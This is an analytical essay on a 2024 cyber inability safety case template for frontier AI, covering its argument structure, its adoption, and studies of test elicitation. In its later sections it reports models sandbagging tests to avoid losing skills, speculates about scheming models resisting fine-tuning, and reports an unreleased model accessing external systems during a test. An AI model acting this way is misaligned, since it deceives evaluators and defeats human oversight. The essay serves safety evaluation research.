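# The reception of Arthur Goemans's cyber inability safety case template

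## What does the cyber inability template argue?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took an interest much later, and in 2024 nobody had a settled method for writing one. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) sketched a method for one danger, hacking. It offers an outline that a developer could fill in to argue that a model is not capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk.

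Arthur Goemans wrote the template while affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. His co-authors were Marie Davidsen Buhl and Jonas Schuett of GovAI, and Tomek Korbak, Jessica Wang, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Goemans has a background in EU law and policy. *Arthur Goemans*, an undated biography from the University of Cambridge's Bennett School, lists him as a research fellow at RAND, a policy research organisation, and an "incoming" research scholar at GovAI. GovAI's *Team* page, which has a 2026 copyright notice, does not list him, so RAND is the last post that can be given with any confidence.

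### Safety cases and inability arguments

Safety cases grew out of dissatisfaction with design rules. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) recount in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport once treated safety as a matter of following such rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that the rules did not lead companies to examine the safety of their systems comprehensively. With a safety case, the system counts as unsafe until the developer argues convincingly that it is safe, and a checklist of good practices is not enough. The developer typically writes the case before a big decision, such as whether to release a product. A reviewer inside or outside the company then examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence for the method, though practitioners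 mostly consider it effective.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities count as dangerous and what the developer will do when a model reaches them. It applies to every frontier model the developer builds, while a safety case concerns one model. Suppose a framework requires extra safeguards once a model passes some score on a hacking test. If a new model falls short of that score, the developer has complied with its framework, but to make a safety case it would also have to explain why a model below the score is safe enough to release.

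A developer might defend a model as safe on several grounds. Suppose a user asks for working attack code. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not produce it even with no safeguards in place. In a control argument, the developer claims that the safeguards prevent the model from doing the harm, whatever it might manage without them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model has the ability and relies on its consistent good behaviour. Goemans and colleagues chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood of these, and because developers were already relying on it, often without spelling it out. The UK AI Security Institute makes the same point in *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, a plain-language account of the paper. Anyone who cites a capability test to show that a model is safe is making an inability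 argument, and points of disagreement are easier to find once the argument is written down.

### From the top claim to the test scores

The template uses Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE), a notation that breaks a broad claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each. "This model cannot help cyberattackers" is too vague to test, so the writer of the case divides it into narrower claims and replaces some of those with measurable ones. For example, "the model is bad at finding vulnerabilities" becomes "the model scored badly on a set of vulnerability-finding exercises". Each step depends on an assumption, which CAE records as a side-claim. The narrower claims must together cover the whole of the original, and the exercises must be representative of finding vulnerabilities in practice. The writer should also list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim in the case might fail.

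The template's top-level claim is that the model as a whole poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues develop only the branch about cyber risk, leaving aside others such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. They split cyber risk into conventional attacks (labelled C2.1) and novel attacks (C2.2). Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders already see and understand, so a developer can list the important ones and test the model on them. Novel attacks would use methods that nobody yet knows, so it may be impossible to write tests for them in advance.

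The developer therefore supports C2.2 by monitoring and responding. It must show that it monitors both the use of its model and the wider threat landscape, probably with help from government agencies and specialist firms. It needs a written protocol for revising the safety case when monitoring reveals something new, and an emergency procedure for taking the model offline quickly if the case appears to be failing. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters. Harm could arrive faster than anyone can detect and respond to it, and the developer may be unable to take an open-source model offline because other people hold copies. Developers also have strong incentives not to shut down a model or withdraw it from the market. The paper leaves the remedies for both to whoever writes a full case.

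C2.2 fits oddly in an inability argument because it relies on monitoring and an off switch, which surely count as safeguards under the paper's own definition (any technical or social mechanism for managing the harms of deployment). The template therefore argues for inability only for known kinds of attack. For unknown kinds, it offers a response plan and the remark that language models released up to 2024 had not led to novel attacks.

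The split between conventional and novel attacks also has a small gap. A technique that researchers have described but nobody has yet used fits neither definition, because defenders do not currently observe it and it is not unknown. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for their side-claim that the two categories are opposites and together cover all attacks, because they take it to be true by logic. Defining "novel" as "everything that is not conventional" would close the gap, but would require still more monitoring.

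On the conventional side, the developer next chooses risk models, each of which combines an attacker, a method of harm and a target. Attackers fall into seven tiers, from a non-technical novice to a well-resourced nation state that may spend up to $1 billion and several years on one operation. Methods include exploiting vulnerabilities, writing malware and targeted phishing, and targets range from soft ones to hardened national infrastructure. The developer should look for all the unacceptable combinations but has to test at least the "easiest", meaning those that require the least sophisticated capabilities that could still do harm. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the AI model cannot enable even these, any other area is unlikely to be of high concern.

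The argument assumes that hacking skill is cumulative. A model must supply roughly what a junior professional knows to raise a beginner to that level, and more to raise the junior professional to the next. A model that cannot do the first should therefore fail at the second. This seems right for a model that is weak across the board. It is less secure for a model with uneven abilities, because an expert might want help with only one tedious step, such as reading through a large body of code, and might make good use of output that a beginner could not interpret. The template says only that a model that cannot help beginners is "unlikely" to help more skilled attackers, and its argument supports nothing stronger. It also asks the developer to justify its choice of risk models, and notes as a defeater that states may keep some methods of attack secret, in which case the developer would need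 help from national cybersecurity authorities to learn of them.

### The non-expert and the power grid

The paper's example is a "technical non-expert" who tries to find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure, such as the energy or water supply. This person, who might be a data analyst or an engineer, has little or no knowledge of cybersecurity and has up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The next tier up, the "cybersecurity apprentice", has the same resources and one to three years of professional experience. The developer has to show that the model cannot raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level or beyond.

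A developer cannot let test subjects attack a real power grid, so it uses proxy tasks, which are test tasks that stand in for a real-world ability that nobody can test directly. Here the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver uses hacking skills to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters, that the designers have hidden in a prepared system. A program can grade each challenge by checking whether the solver found the flag. One suite of challenges covers discovering flaws, for instance by identifying which file contains a flaw and then which lines of code, and another covers exploiting them. The paper assesses a hypothetical model and reports no results, so the scores below are invented.

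| Invented scores | Discovery (40 challenges) | Exploitation (30 challenges) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert with internet search only | 6 | 3 |
| Apprentice with internet search only (the threshold) | 18 | 12 |
| Non-expert using the model | 11 | 6 |
| Model working as an agent, with some human help | 9 | 5 |

The bottom two rows come from different kinds of evaluation. An experiment with human participants is closer to how a beginner would use a chatbot, but it is expensive and difficult to do well. The agent run matters because an attacker with some technical skill could build an agent around the model, and that agent might do better than the attacker would by chatting with the model. Both scores are below the apprentice's, so the developer would conclude from these numbers that this risk model is of no concern.

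Yet the non-expert's discovery score has nearly doubled, from 6 to 11, so using the model has clearly improved the attacker's performance, which is called uplift. This uplift does not count against the model, because the template's claim fails only when uplift moves the attacker to a higher tier.

Low scores support the conclusion only if the side-claims also hold, and a mistake in one of them can overturn the conclusion without changing any measurement of the model. For example, if the apprentices whom the developer recruited were enthusiasts who do these puzzles every weekend, the threshold of 18 overstates what an ordinary apprentice can do. If the true figure is 10, the non-expert with the model has already passed it. Similarly, if the flaws in real infrastructure are easier to find than those in the suite, a model could fail the suite and still help an attacker. Separate scores for discovery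 and exploitation may also miss what happens when someone combines the two skills. Goemans and colleagues want experiments and expert judgement to support the choice of tasks and thresholds, and outside validation in case evaluators favour tasks on which the model does badly.

The developer must also show that it chose suitable kinds of evaluation, ran them without material errors, and brought out the model's full ability, with no deliberate underperformance by the model. Even then, it has covered only one risk model. Phishing, malware and attacks on other targets need their own chains of claims. The example may not be the easiest case, since the same data analyst would presumably need less skill to attack a small shop than a power company.

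### What the authors concede

Goemans and colleagues call the template a proof of concept. They say that it does not guarantee safety and that some of its claims could be false for a real model. Their top claim uses a qualitative threshold, "unacceptable" risk, because they thought that nobody could yet reliably evaluate a numerical one for frontier AI and that tying test scores to a figure would suggest false rigour. They leave others to decide how much risk society should accept after weighing the benefits. Buhl and Schuett worked on both the template and a slightly earlier paper by Buhl and colleagues, whose illustrative safety case does use a number. It treats a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths as unacceptable. The template's choice is more honest given the evidence available, but it means two reviewers could accept every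 score in the table above and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Claims in the template are also either true or false, whereas a real developer would be more confident of some than of others. This matters because the argument is long. If, for illustration, the conclusion needed ten independent claims and the developer were 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten hold would be about 60%. The model might still be safe if one of them failed, but the argument would no longer show it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that later work could attach probabilities to the claims and carry them through the argument.

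The authors also acknowledge a shortage of data. The thresholds should reflect how real attackers perform, but volunteers in a study have different motives and constraints. Without reliable human uplift data, the authors write, an inability safety case loses credibility. The skill tiers also don't capture scale. A model that let the same criminals attack a hundred times as many people would leave them in the same tier, and a model that attacked autonomously would not fit the scheme at all. The authors list both problems as subjects for further research.

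Goemans and coauthors regard completeness as perhaps the core challenge. A frontier model is opaque and can do an open-ended range of things, so a developer cannot show that it has thought of every relevant risk model or run enough kinds of evaluation. More tests like those in the example would not settle this, because the doubt is about what nobody thought to test.

The AI Security Institute adds that the argument suits models of low capability and that confidence in it should fall as scores approach the threshold. On the invented figures, an error of a few points in the apprentice baseline matters a great deal if an agent solves 17 discovery challenges, but hardly at all if it solves 9. For more capable models, the institute expects developers to need arguments about safeguards too, though these will usually still depend on some claims about inability. Even for the models of the time, it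 says, a full safety case would include arguments about the organisation behind the model, such as whether it has an appropriate safety culture and whether the relevant staff have the right knowledge and training. The plan for novel attacks already depends on such things, because it needs people who can recognise the warning signs and are willing to take a profitable product offline.

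## Have developers and governments adopted it?

There is no public sign that any developer has published a cyber safety case in the template's form, or that any law or official code cites the template. Adoption would mean that a developer filled in the template's claims for a real model and relied on the result when deciding whether to release it. Some later work cites the template, including work by its own authors. Much company practice resembles it, but this is weak evidence of influence because developers were making inability arguments before November 2024.

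### How a developer could use it

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frontier safety frameworks before the next summit, in early 2025. Four companies had frameworks by the time Buhl and colleagues wrote later that year. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, later counted twelve in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The companies did not promise to write safety cases, which Goemans and colleagues correctly describe only as "consistent with" the Seoul commitments.

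An inability case could show that one model stays below the threshold in its developer's framework. Buhl and colleagues think such a case could also let a company make looser promises, for example that its safeguards will be "sufficient", because someone would have to defend that word in detail for each model.

It is hard to build a safety case around a company's own threshold. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches the cyber threshold when it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. To use the template, Google would have to turn that phrase into particular attackers, methods and targets, and then into test tasks. It would also need to add a branch about scale, which the template's skill tiers leave out, because a model might cross the threshold by making a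 large number of attacks possible.

The UK AI Security Institute recommended the same use of safety cases in February 2025. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues suggest that a developer send its safety case to outsiders who would try to break the argument. They add that if a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) appeared on social media, the company's response team could consult the safety case to see whether existing safeguards already cover it.

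They illustrate the idea with the inability template's opening claims, but this is not independent endorsement, because three of the four people who wrote the explanation also wrote the template. The institute (AISI) also had a programme to promote. In 2024 it announced that it wanted to be a hub for research on safety case sketches and that it was already working with GovAI and two frontier developers. But Buhl, Hilton and colleagues admit that nobody can yet write "full and correct safety cases" for frontier AI, or knows how to specify the top-level claim. This gave developers who read it in 2025 a fair reason to delay adopting the method.

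### What the companies' frameworks require

Google is the most explicit of the three leading American developers about safety cases, but it requires them only for models more capable than those the template covers. Google DeepMind requires one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. Below that level, Google makes the inability argument, counting the model as acceptable "because it should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to such harm. Google tests for these capabilities, with added tools and computing power, and sets alert thresholds a little below the critical levels. But nobody at Google has to write out the side-claims and defeaters, which was the purpose of the template. For safety cases, Google refers readers to a different paper, in which its own researchers argue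 that a model is unable to scheme.

Anthropic came closer to the template's form a month before the template appeared. In October 2024, it dropped its fixed list of tests and began to require an affirmative case that each model it assessed was far enough from the company's capability thresholds. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes the process as "inspired by safety case methodologies". The current version of the policy has moved away from this, and Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models together. The policy's table of thresholds covers chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyber, so a cyber inability case would have no threshold in the policy to argue against.

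OpenAI made the inability argument openly without calling it a safety case. Version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, said that "our models' own limitations" had until then given the company confidence that the models were safe to deploy. OpenAI's evaluations had found that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI produces Capabilities Reports on what a model can do and Safeguards Reports on how well its protections work, and uses both when deciding on a release. A safety case would need the same evidence plus an argument that it is enough to justify release.

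The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, also recommends an approach similar to the template's. Its report *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends modelling threats by the attacker's skills, tools and resources, from novices to the most advanced hacking groups. But Goemans and colleagues took their risk models mainly from earlier work by Nevo and colleagues and from the UK institute, so the similarity could equally come from shared sources. The starting points also differ. The Frontier Model Forum says that threat modelling typically begins with the most severe outcomes, such as destructive attacks on infrastructure, while the template tells developers to test at least the easiest route to unacceptable harm.

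The part of company practice that legislators adopted was the framework. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. OpenAI now has a second document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out its protocols for managing catastrophic risk under the Californian law and summarises its safety framework for the EU's code of practice. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. A regulator may yet cite the template in guidance, which would hardly be surprising given that a government institute co-wrote it, but a citation alone would not amount to adoption.

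### Safety cases or risk reports

Joshua Clymer, whose 2024 work with colleagues sorted safety arguments into inability, control, trustworthiness and deference, doubts that safety cases suit American politics. In the nuclear industry they run to hundreds of pages and take a long time to review. They are most popular in Europe, and European regulation has a bad reputation in Washington. Clymer advises avoiding the term in the United States and asking companies for risk reports, which describe the risks a company has observed without having to persuade anyone that the model is safe. Clymer thinks companies could write comprehensive safety cases now, but that publishing them is more work than it is worth.

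Buhl and colleagues justify the heavier burden by arguing that developers understand their models far better than regulators do, so it is efficient to make developers work out what safety requires and defend the answer. Detailed rules would also go out of date quickly, and the few frontier developers can afford the cost. The drawback is that safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders would find it harder to tell whether a regulator is reviewing them properly than to check whether a company followed a clear public rule.

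Buhl and colleagues describe an interim arrangement in which a regulator collects safety cases but cannot block a release, which is close to what Clymer wants. They disagree mainly about what should happen when a developer cannot show that its model is safe. Under a safety case regime, the model then counts as unsafe and the developer should not release it. If only a risk report is required, the developer may release the model once it has published the report, even if the report is alarming.

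Anthropic has moved toward Clymer's position, though for a different reason. Earlier versions of its policy committed the company to reducing the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now argues that if careful developers pause alone, the least careful will set the pace. In its Risk Reports, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms. Anthropic still recommends that the whole industry be held to making a "strong argument" that its models are safe, but says it cannot commit to following that standard alone.

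Even at GovAI, where Goemans worked on the template, one researcher supports risk reports. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the researcher's 2026 review, suggests that Google publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports and does not suggest safety cases for models below the critical levels. The review gives the researcher's view, not GovAI's. Still, Clymer seems to have been right about the politics so far. It is unclear whether the public is better protected, since a report that need not reach a conclusion is easier to write but also easier to ignore.

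### Which models does the argument still fit?

The inability argument has become harder to make for the strongest models. By December 2025, eight months after crediting its models' limitations with keeping them safe, OpenAI was planning "as though each new model could reach 'High' levels of cybersecurity capability". OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says that a High model can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through flaws unknown to the defenders, or give meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI was in effect presuming its models dangerous, as a safety case does, but it prepared safeguards instead of trying to rebut the presumption. It has since rated several models High, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

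OpenAI has not reported how a High model would perform in the template's worked example, but one that meets either half of the definition would surely raise the non-expert to the apprentice's level. The developer could then no longer infer from failure on the easiest route that the model will fail on the harder ones, so it would have to test each of those separately. Even if the model failed on all of them, the top-level claim would not hold, because one unacceptable route is enough to defeat it. The developer could decide that the easiest route was less harmful than it had thought and choose a harder one. That might be an honest correction, but a reviewer should be suspicious if the developer raises the threshold just as the model reaches it. Otherwise the developer has to concede that the model could help the non-expert and explain what will stop it from doing so.

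Google's framework suggests what the explanation would contain. Google DeepMind looks at how often the protected model refuses harmful requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, and how widely the company will release it. Safeguards may include checking users' identities and suspending accounts. Google also considers whether rivals already offer an equally capable model with weaker protections, since its own release would then add less risk. This argument is about the market, so it is neither an inability argument nor a safeguards argument. It could make a model more acceptable because another developer had been careless. Anthropic allows similar reasoning, but if it plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

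Inability arguments still play a smaller role here, because they help determine how strong the safeguards must be. A developer might concede that a model is High but argue that it is not Critical, OpenAI's next level. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it could not rule this out for its then-unreleased model Astra. Its evaluations had not established that Astra was Critical, but an inability argument fails if the developer cannot rule the ability out. OpenAI stopped internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

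In 2026 models also broke into real organisations' systems during tests. eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that one of OpenAI's unreleased models accessed external systems during an internal cyber test. The incident involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved.

The template does not cover such an event. It considers attacks by people who use a model, and it informs the decision to deploy, but this model had not yet been released to the public. In November 2024 Goemans and colleagues called autonomous attacks "speculative at this stage" and proposed to extend the scheme if the concern became pressing, as it did in less than two years. They also do not discuss the risk of testing for inability, which involves letting a model try to hack systems. If the model is good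 at hacking, a badly contained test is dangerous, so the developer needs safeguards before it knows whether the model requires them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also isolated risky work from the internet and expanded its automated monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the activity it monitors.

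These measures relate to two concerns in the template, that harm might happen too quickly for monitoring to prevent it and that developers would resist shutting things down. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false; otherwise they should pause the activity. An hour could be a long time in an automated attack. The record is more encouraging on the second concern, since OpenAI accepted "great cost and delays", although it was delaying research rather than withdrawing a product that customers were paying for.

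Some developers could still use the template much as written, because a small model, or one well behind the frontier, may fail even the easiest test by a wide margin. An inability claim is less secure when the margin is narrow. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an outside record of Google's disclosures for a 2026 model, lists the model as having reached the cyber alert threshold but not the critical level. Google was therefore still relying on an inability claim, but for a model close enough to the critical level that a modest testing error could reverse the conclusion. Anthropic had the same difficulty with automated AI research. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds in that field, but found this increasingly hard to establish with confidence (Anthropic 2026). It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model even though the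 threshold did not yet require one.

Inability matters most when a developer publicly releases a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Anyone who has the weights may be able to remove the safeguards, as Google DeepMind acknowledges, and the developer cannot recall the copies, so an argument based on safeguards is weak. The developer has to show that the model could not do the harm even after a hostile user had trained it further for hacking, or argue that the benefits of release outweigh the risk. Google's framework allows for the second argument.

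## Do poor test results show that a model lacks the ability?

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers did not bring the ability out, or because it sandbagged, meaning it underperformed on purpose. Goemans and colleagues therefore let a developer rely on a low score only if two further claims hold. C8.1 is that the testers put enough effort into elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability with tools, better prompts or extra training. C8.2 is that the model did not sandbag. Goemans and colleagues assume, without offering evidence, that weak elicitation and sandbagging are the only important ways a test can understate a model's ability.

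How much effort testers need to make depends on the attacker. Testers worried about a data analyst with $1,000 may stop sooner than those worried about a nation state. At the most demanding standard, testers give the model tools such as a web browser, build it into an agent and fine-tune it by training it further on examples of solved tasks. They repeat this until the model no longer fails for trivial reasons and more work brings little improvement. They also follow public leaderboards to learn what works for others, and keep transcripts for independent reviewers.

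The template lists three defeaters here. People who find a better technique may keep it to themselves (D8.1). Attackers may have better training data than the testers, such as a state's private database of software flaws, and fine-tuning can also fail for technical reasons, such as training examples that teach a method unsuited to the model (both D8.2). Goemans and colleagues expect fine-tuning to expose a model that is sandbagging, or deliberately holding back, because training pushes it towards correct solutions. A scheming model could resist only after a sudden jump in capability (D8.3), which developers can look for by tracking how ability grows across a family of models.

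Goemans and his coauthors recommend setting thresholds low enough that a model could do somewhat better in the real world than in the test, through secret techniques or better data, without becoming dangerous. They leave the technical failures of fine-tuning for whoever writes a full safety case to address.

### Putting probabilities on the argument

The most detailed direct response to the template, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), came three months later and took up the suggestion to attach probabilities to the claims. It used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. The developer first argues that the system is safe, then searches for doubts about that argument, called defeaters. The developer tries to resolve these and decides whether any that remain are acceptable. Until someone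 resolves a defeater, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it in the argument.

One of the method's measures can help show how much a test score adds to the support for a claim. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the claim's probability given the evidence and its probability before the evidence, or log(P(C|E)/P(C)). If a developer was already 90% sure that a model was harmless and is 91% sure after the test, the test has added almost no support for that claim.

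Failing a test is stronger evidence that a model lacks a skill when the testers are good at eliciting that skill. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer is 50% sure before the test that the model lacks the skill, and that a model without it would fail 95% of the time. If the testers elicit well, a model with the skill would fail only 10% of the time, so a failure raises the developer's confidence that the skill is missing to about 90%. If they elicit badly and a model with the skill would fail 60% of the time, a failure raises that confidence to only about 61%.

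Barrett and colleagues used a panel of simulated experts to estimate how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and divided 40 roles among them, such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. The procedure imitates the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. It ended when the standard deviation of the answers was below ten percentage points, or after five rounds. The final average gave more weight to copies whose answers varied less between rounds.

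| Defeater | Estimated chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| D2.1: harm outpaces monitoring | 71% |
| D2.2: developers resist shutting a model down | 67% |
| D3.1: serious methods of attack stay secret | 69% |
| D5.1: evaluators favour tasks that the model fails | 66% |
| D5.2: combined scores miss real abilities | 68% |
| D8.1: testers cannot see others' improvements | 62% |
| D8.2: attackers' better data undermines the test | 73% |
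| D8.3: the model schemes its way past fine-tuning | 19% |

These figures are weak evidence. The panel consists of fifty copies of one model, which share the same training and blind spots. It also had no test results to judge, because the template assesses a hypothetical model. Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, and each estimate had a standard deviation of only four to seven points, but this shows only that the estimates are consistent, not that they are correct. They also tested the panel on 100 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site, where it was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters. However, those questions had definite yes-or-no answers, unlike the claim that "combined scores miss real abilities".

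The estimates were meant partly to help a developer decide which defeater to investigate first, but they hardly do so because seven of the eight lie within eleven points of each other. The authors expect further work on a safety case to deal with most of the defeaters. The 19% for scheming is probably the most dated figure, because GPT-4o-mini's knowledge cutoff was October 2023 and the panel had no information about later models.

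The paper's arithmetic is more useful. Barrett and colleagues asked how sure a developer must be of each part of an argument to be 95% sure of its conclusion. They worked this out for a fragment they wrote themselves to expand C2.2, the template's claim about novel attacks. In the fragment, the developer detects a new kind of attack within one day, revises the safety case within five and takes the model offline within one more. The fragment has seven components: evidence and a side-claim for each of the three steps, and a final side-claim that the steps follow one another without delay.

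If the components are independent and all of them must hold, the probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, a developer equally confident in all seven components would need to be about 99.3% sure of each (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95), including the claim that executives would switch off a profitable product within a day. With the authors' illustrative figures, which include 60% for detection, 90% for revision and 80% for shutdown, confidence in the conclusion falls to 20%.

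Independence is doubtful here, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, because the same team and budget may serve all three steps. If the components tend to hold or fail together, the developer needs less confidence in each, and if all seven always hold or fail together, 95% confidence in each is enough. Barrett and colleagues' second method adds up the doubts instead and gives almost the same answer, because seven doubts of about 0.7 percentage points add up to about five points. They describe this method as assuming independence too, but it does not need to, because the chance that at least one component fails can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. So 99.3% confidence in each component is always enough, and it may be more than necessary.

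The paper adds other caveats. A more thorough safety case can look worse than a careless one, because every extra claim lowers the product. Simple multiplication also ignores the confidence that a second, different line of argument for the same claim could add. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves advise using such numbers to compare versions of an argument, not as absolute probabilities. The fragment concerns monitoring, so the 99.3% is not an estimate of confidence in C8.1 or C8.2, which depends on how far testers typically fall short.

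### How much can extra effort raise the scores?

Even a small budget can greatly improve a model's test results. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the performance of an open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, with eight GPU-hours, which cost less than $36, and no outside help for the model. Their main test was 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high school students. The basic agent succeeded 58% of the time, and they raised this to above 81% within the budget.

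Wei and colleagues tried five ways of improving the agent: more attempts, more steps per attempt, rewritten prompts, a redesigned workflow and further training. Rewriting the prompts gave the largest improvement for its cost. After each failure, the model read the record of what it had tried and added new guidance to its own instructions. For the training, they used only 33 of the model's own successful runs on other tasks from the same competition. Five passes through this data improved its results on tasks it had not seen, but ten passes made its answers less varied, so repeated attempts helped less.

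This complicates the template's sliding scale of effort. The "technical non-expert" in its worked example has $1,000, roughly 28 times what Wei and colleagues spent, and Wei and colleagues' methods require some engineering skill but no knowledge of hacking. A developer that puts less effort into elicitation because the attacker is unsophisticated may therefore miss improvements that the attacker could afford. However, the gains were largest where the agent could start afresh after each failure, which real targets may not allow. A login page, for example, may lock the account after a few wrong guesses, although an attacker can sometimes copy the target and practise offline.

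OpenAI found much less room for improvement in its own open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained the model specifically to solve capture-the-flag challenges and gave it a browser, but the model's cyber scores barely rose. It skipped browsing 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses as an agent, not gaps in its knowledge of hacking. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them.

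The two results are compatible. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively to work as an agent, which left testers less to add, whereas Wei and colleagues began with an older model and easier tasks. Some tools also help more than others. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that the number of tasks solved on InterCode CTF, the benchmark from which Wei and colleagues drew their 36 tasks, rose from 39 to 73 when an interactive environment was added. A browser barely helped gpt-oss. Testers therefore can't assume that adding one standard tool amounts to full elicitation.

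More recent work has looked at how long testers let a model run. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examined ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Each model had five attempts at each of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. All ten were still improving at that limit. On a longer exercise, a simulated network attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens.

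In this study, a model counts as "still improving" if its success rate rose by at least about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget. That is a low bar, which a model could clear by succeeding in two more of its 355 attempts. The more worrying finding is that newer models solved more of the hard tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what models can do as they advance.

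The size of the shortfall also differs between models of about the same age, so adding the same amount to every score would not correct for it. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares full runs on Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, with the same runs cut off after $0.80 of spending per task. Without the cut-off, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 18.8 percentage points higher and DeepSeek v4 Flash 10.3 points higher. GPT-5.5 scored only 2.6 points higher, because most of the challenges it could solve cost less than $0.80 each.

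One proposed remedy is to have outsiders compete to get the best performance from AI. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), from Palisade Research, argues that many early evaluations reported poor performance from models that later did much better when others tested them. Palisade hosted two competitions in which teams used AI on hacking challenges. Such competitions would help with D8.1 because they give people a reason to reveal what works, but criminals and intelligence agencies are unlikely to enter.

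Tests can overstate ability too. The penetration-testing survey warns that agents trained on published solutions may face challenges from the same competitions, so a good score could reflect familiarity with the format. For an inability case, this error errs toward caution because it makes the model look more dangerous than it is. Pass-or-fail marking understates ability because it gives no credit for partial progress, which may be all an attacker with some skill needs.

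### Sandbagging and reliance on one kind of test

In 2024 Goemans and colleagues called sandbagging, or doing badly on a test on purpose, hypothetical and thought it very unlikely that the models of the time could do it. That December, Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* that several models had sandbagged an arithmetic test after reading that high scores would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. The researchers had set up the situation to see whether this could happen, and the test did not involve hacking, so the study does not show that any model has concealed a cyber ability.

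Goemans and colleagues also considered sandbagging less relevant to a safety case limited to misuse, presumably because they had in mind a model that schemes for its own ends, such as avoiding shutdown. But a model might in principle do poorly on a hacking test because it objects to hacking. It would then look incapable, and an attacker could recover the ability by training the objection away.

Fine-tuning remains a sensible check, but its results can be hard to interpret. If scores stay flat after training, as they nearly did for gpt-oss, either the model has no further ability or the training failed to bring it out. OpenAI's study of why gpt-oss failed makes the first explanation more likely in that case, but a developer that reports only flat scores has not ruled out inadequate training.

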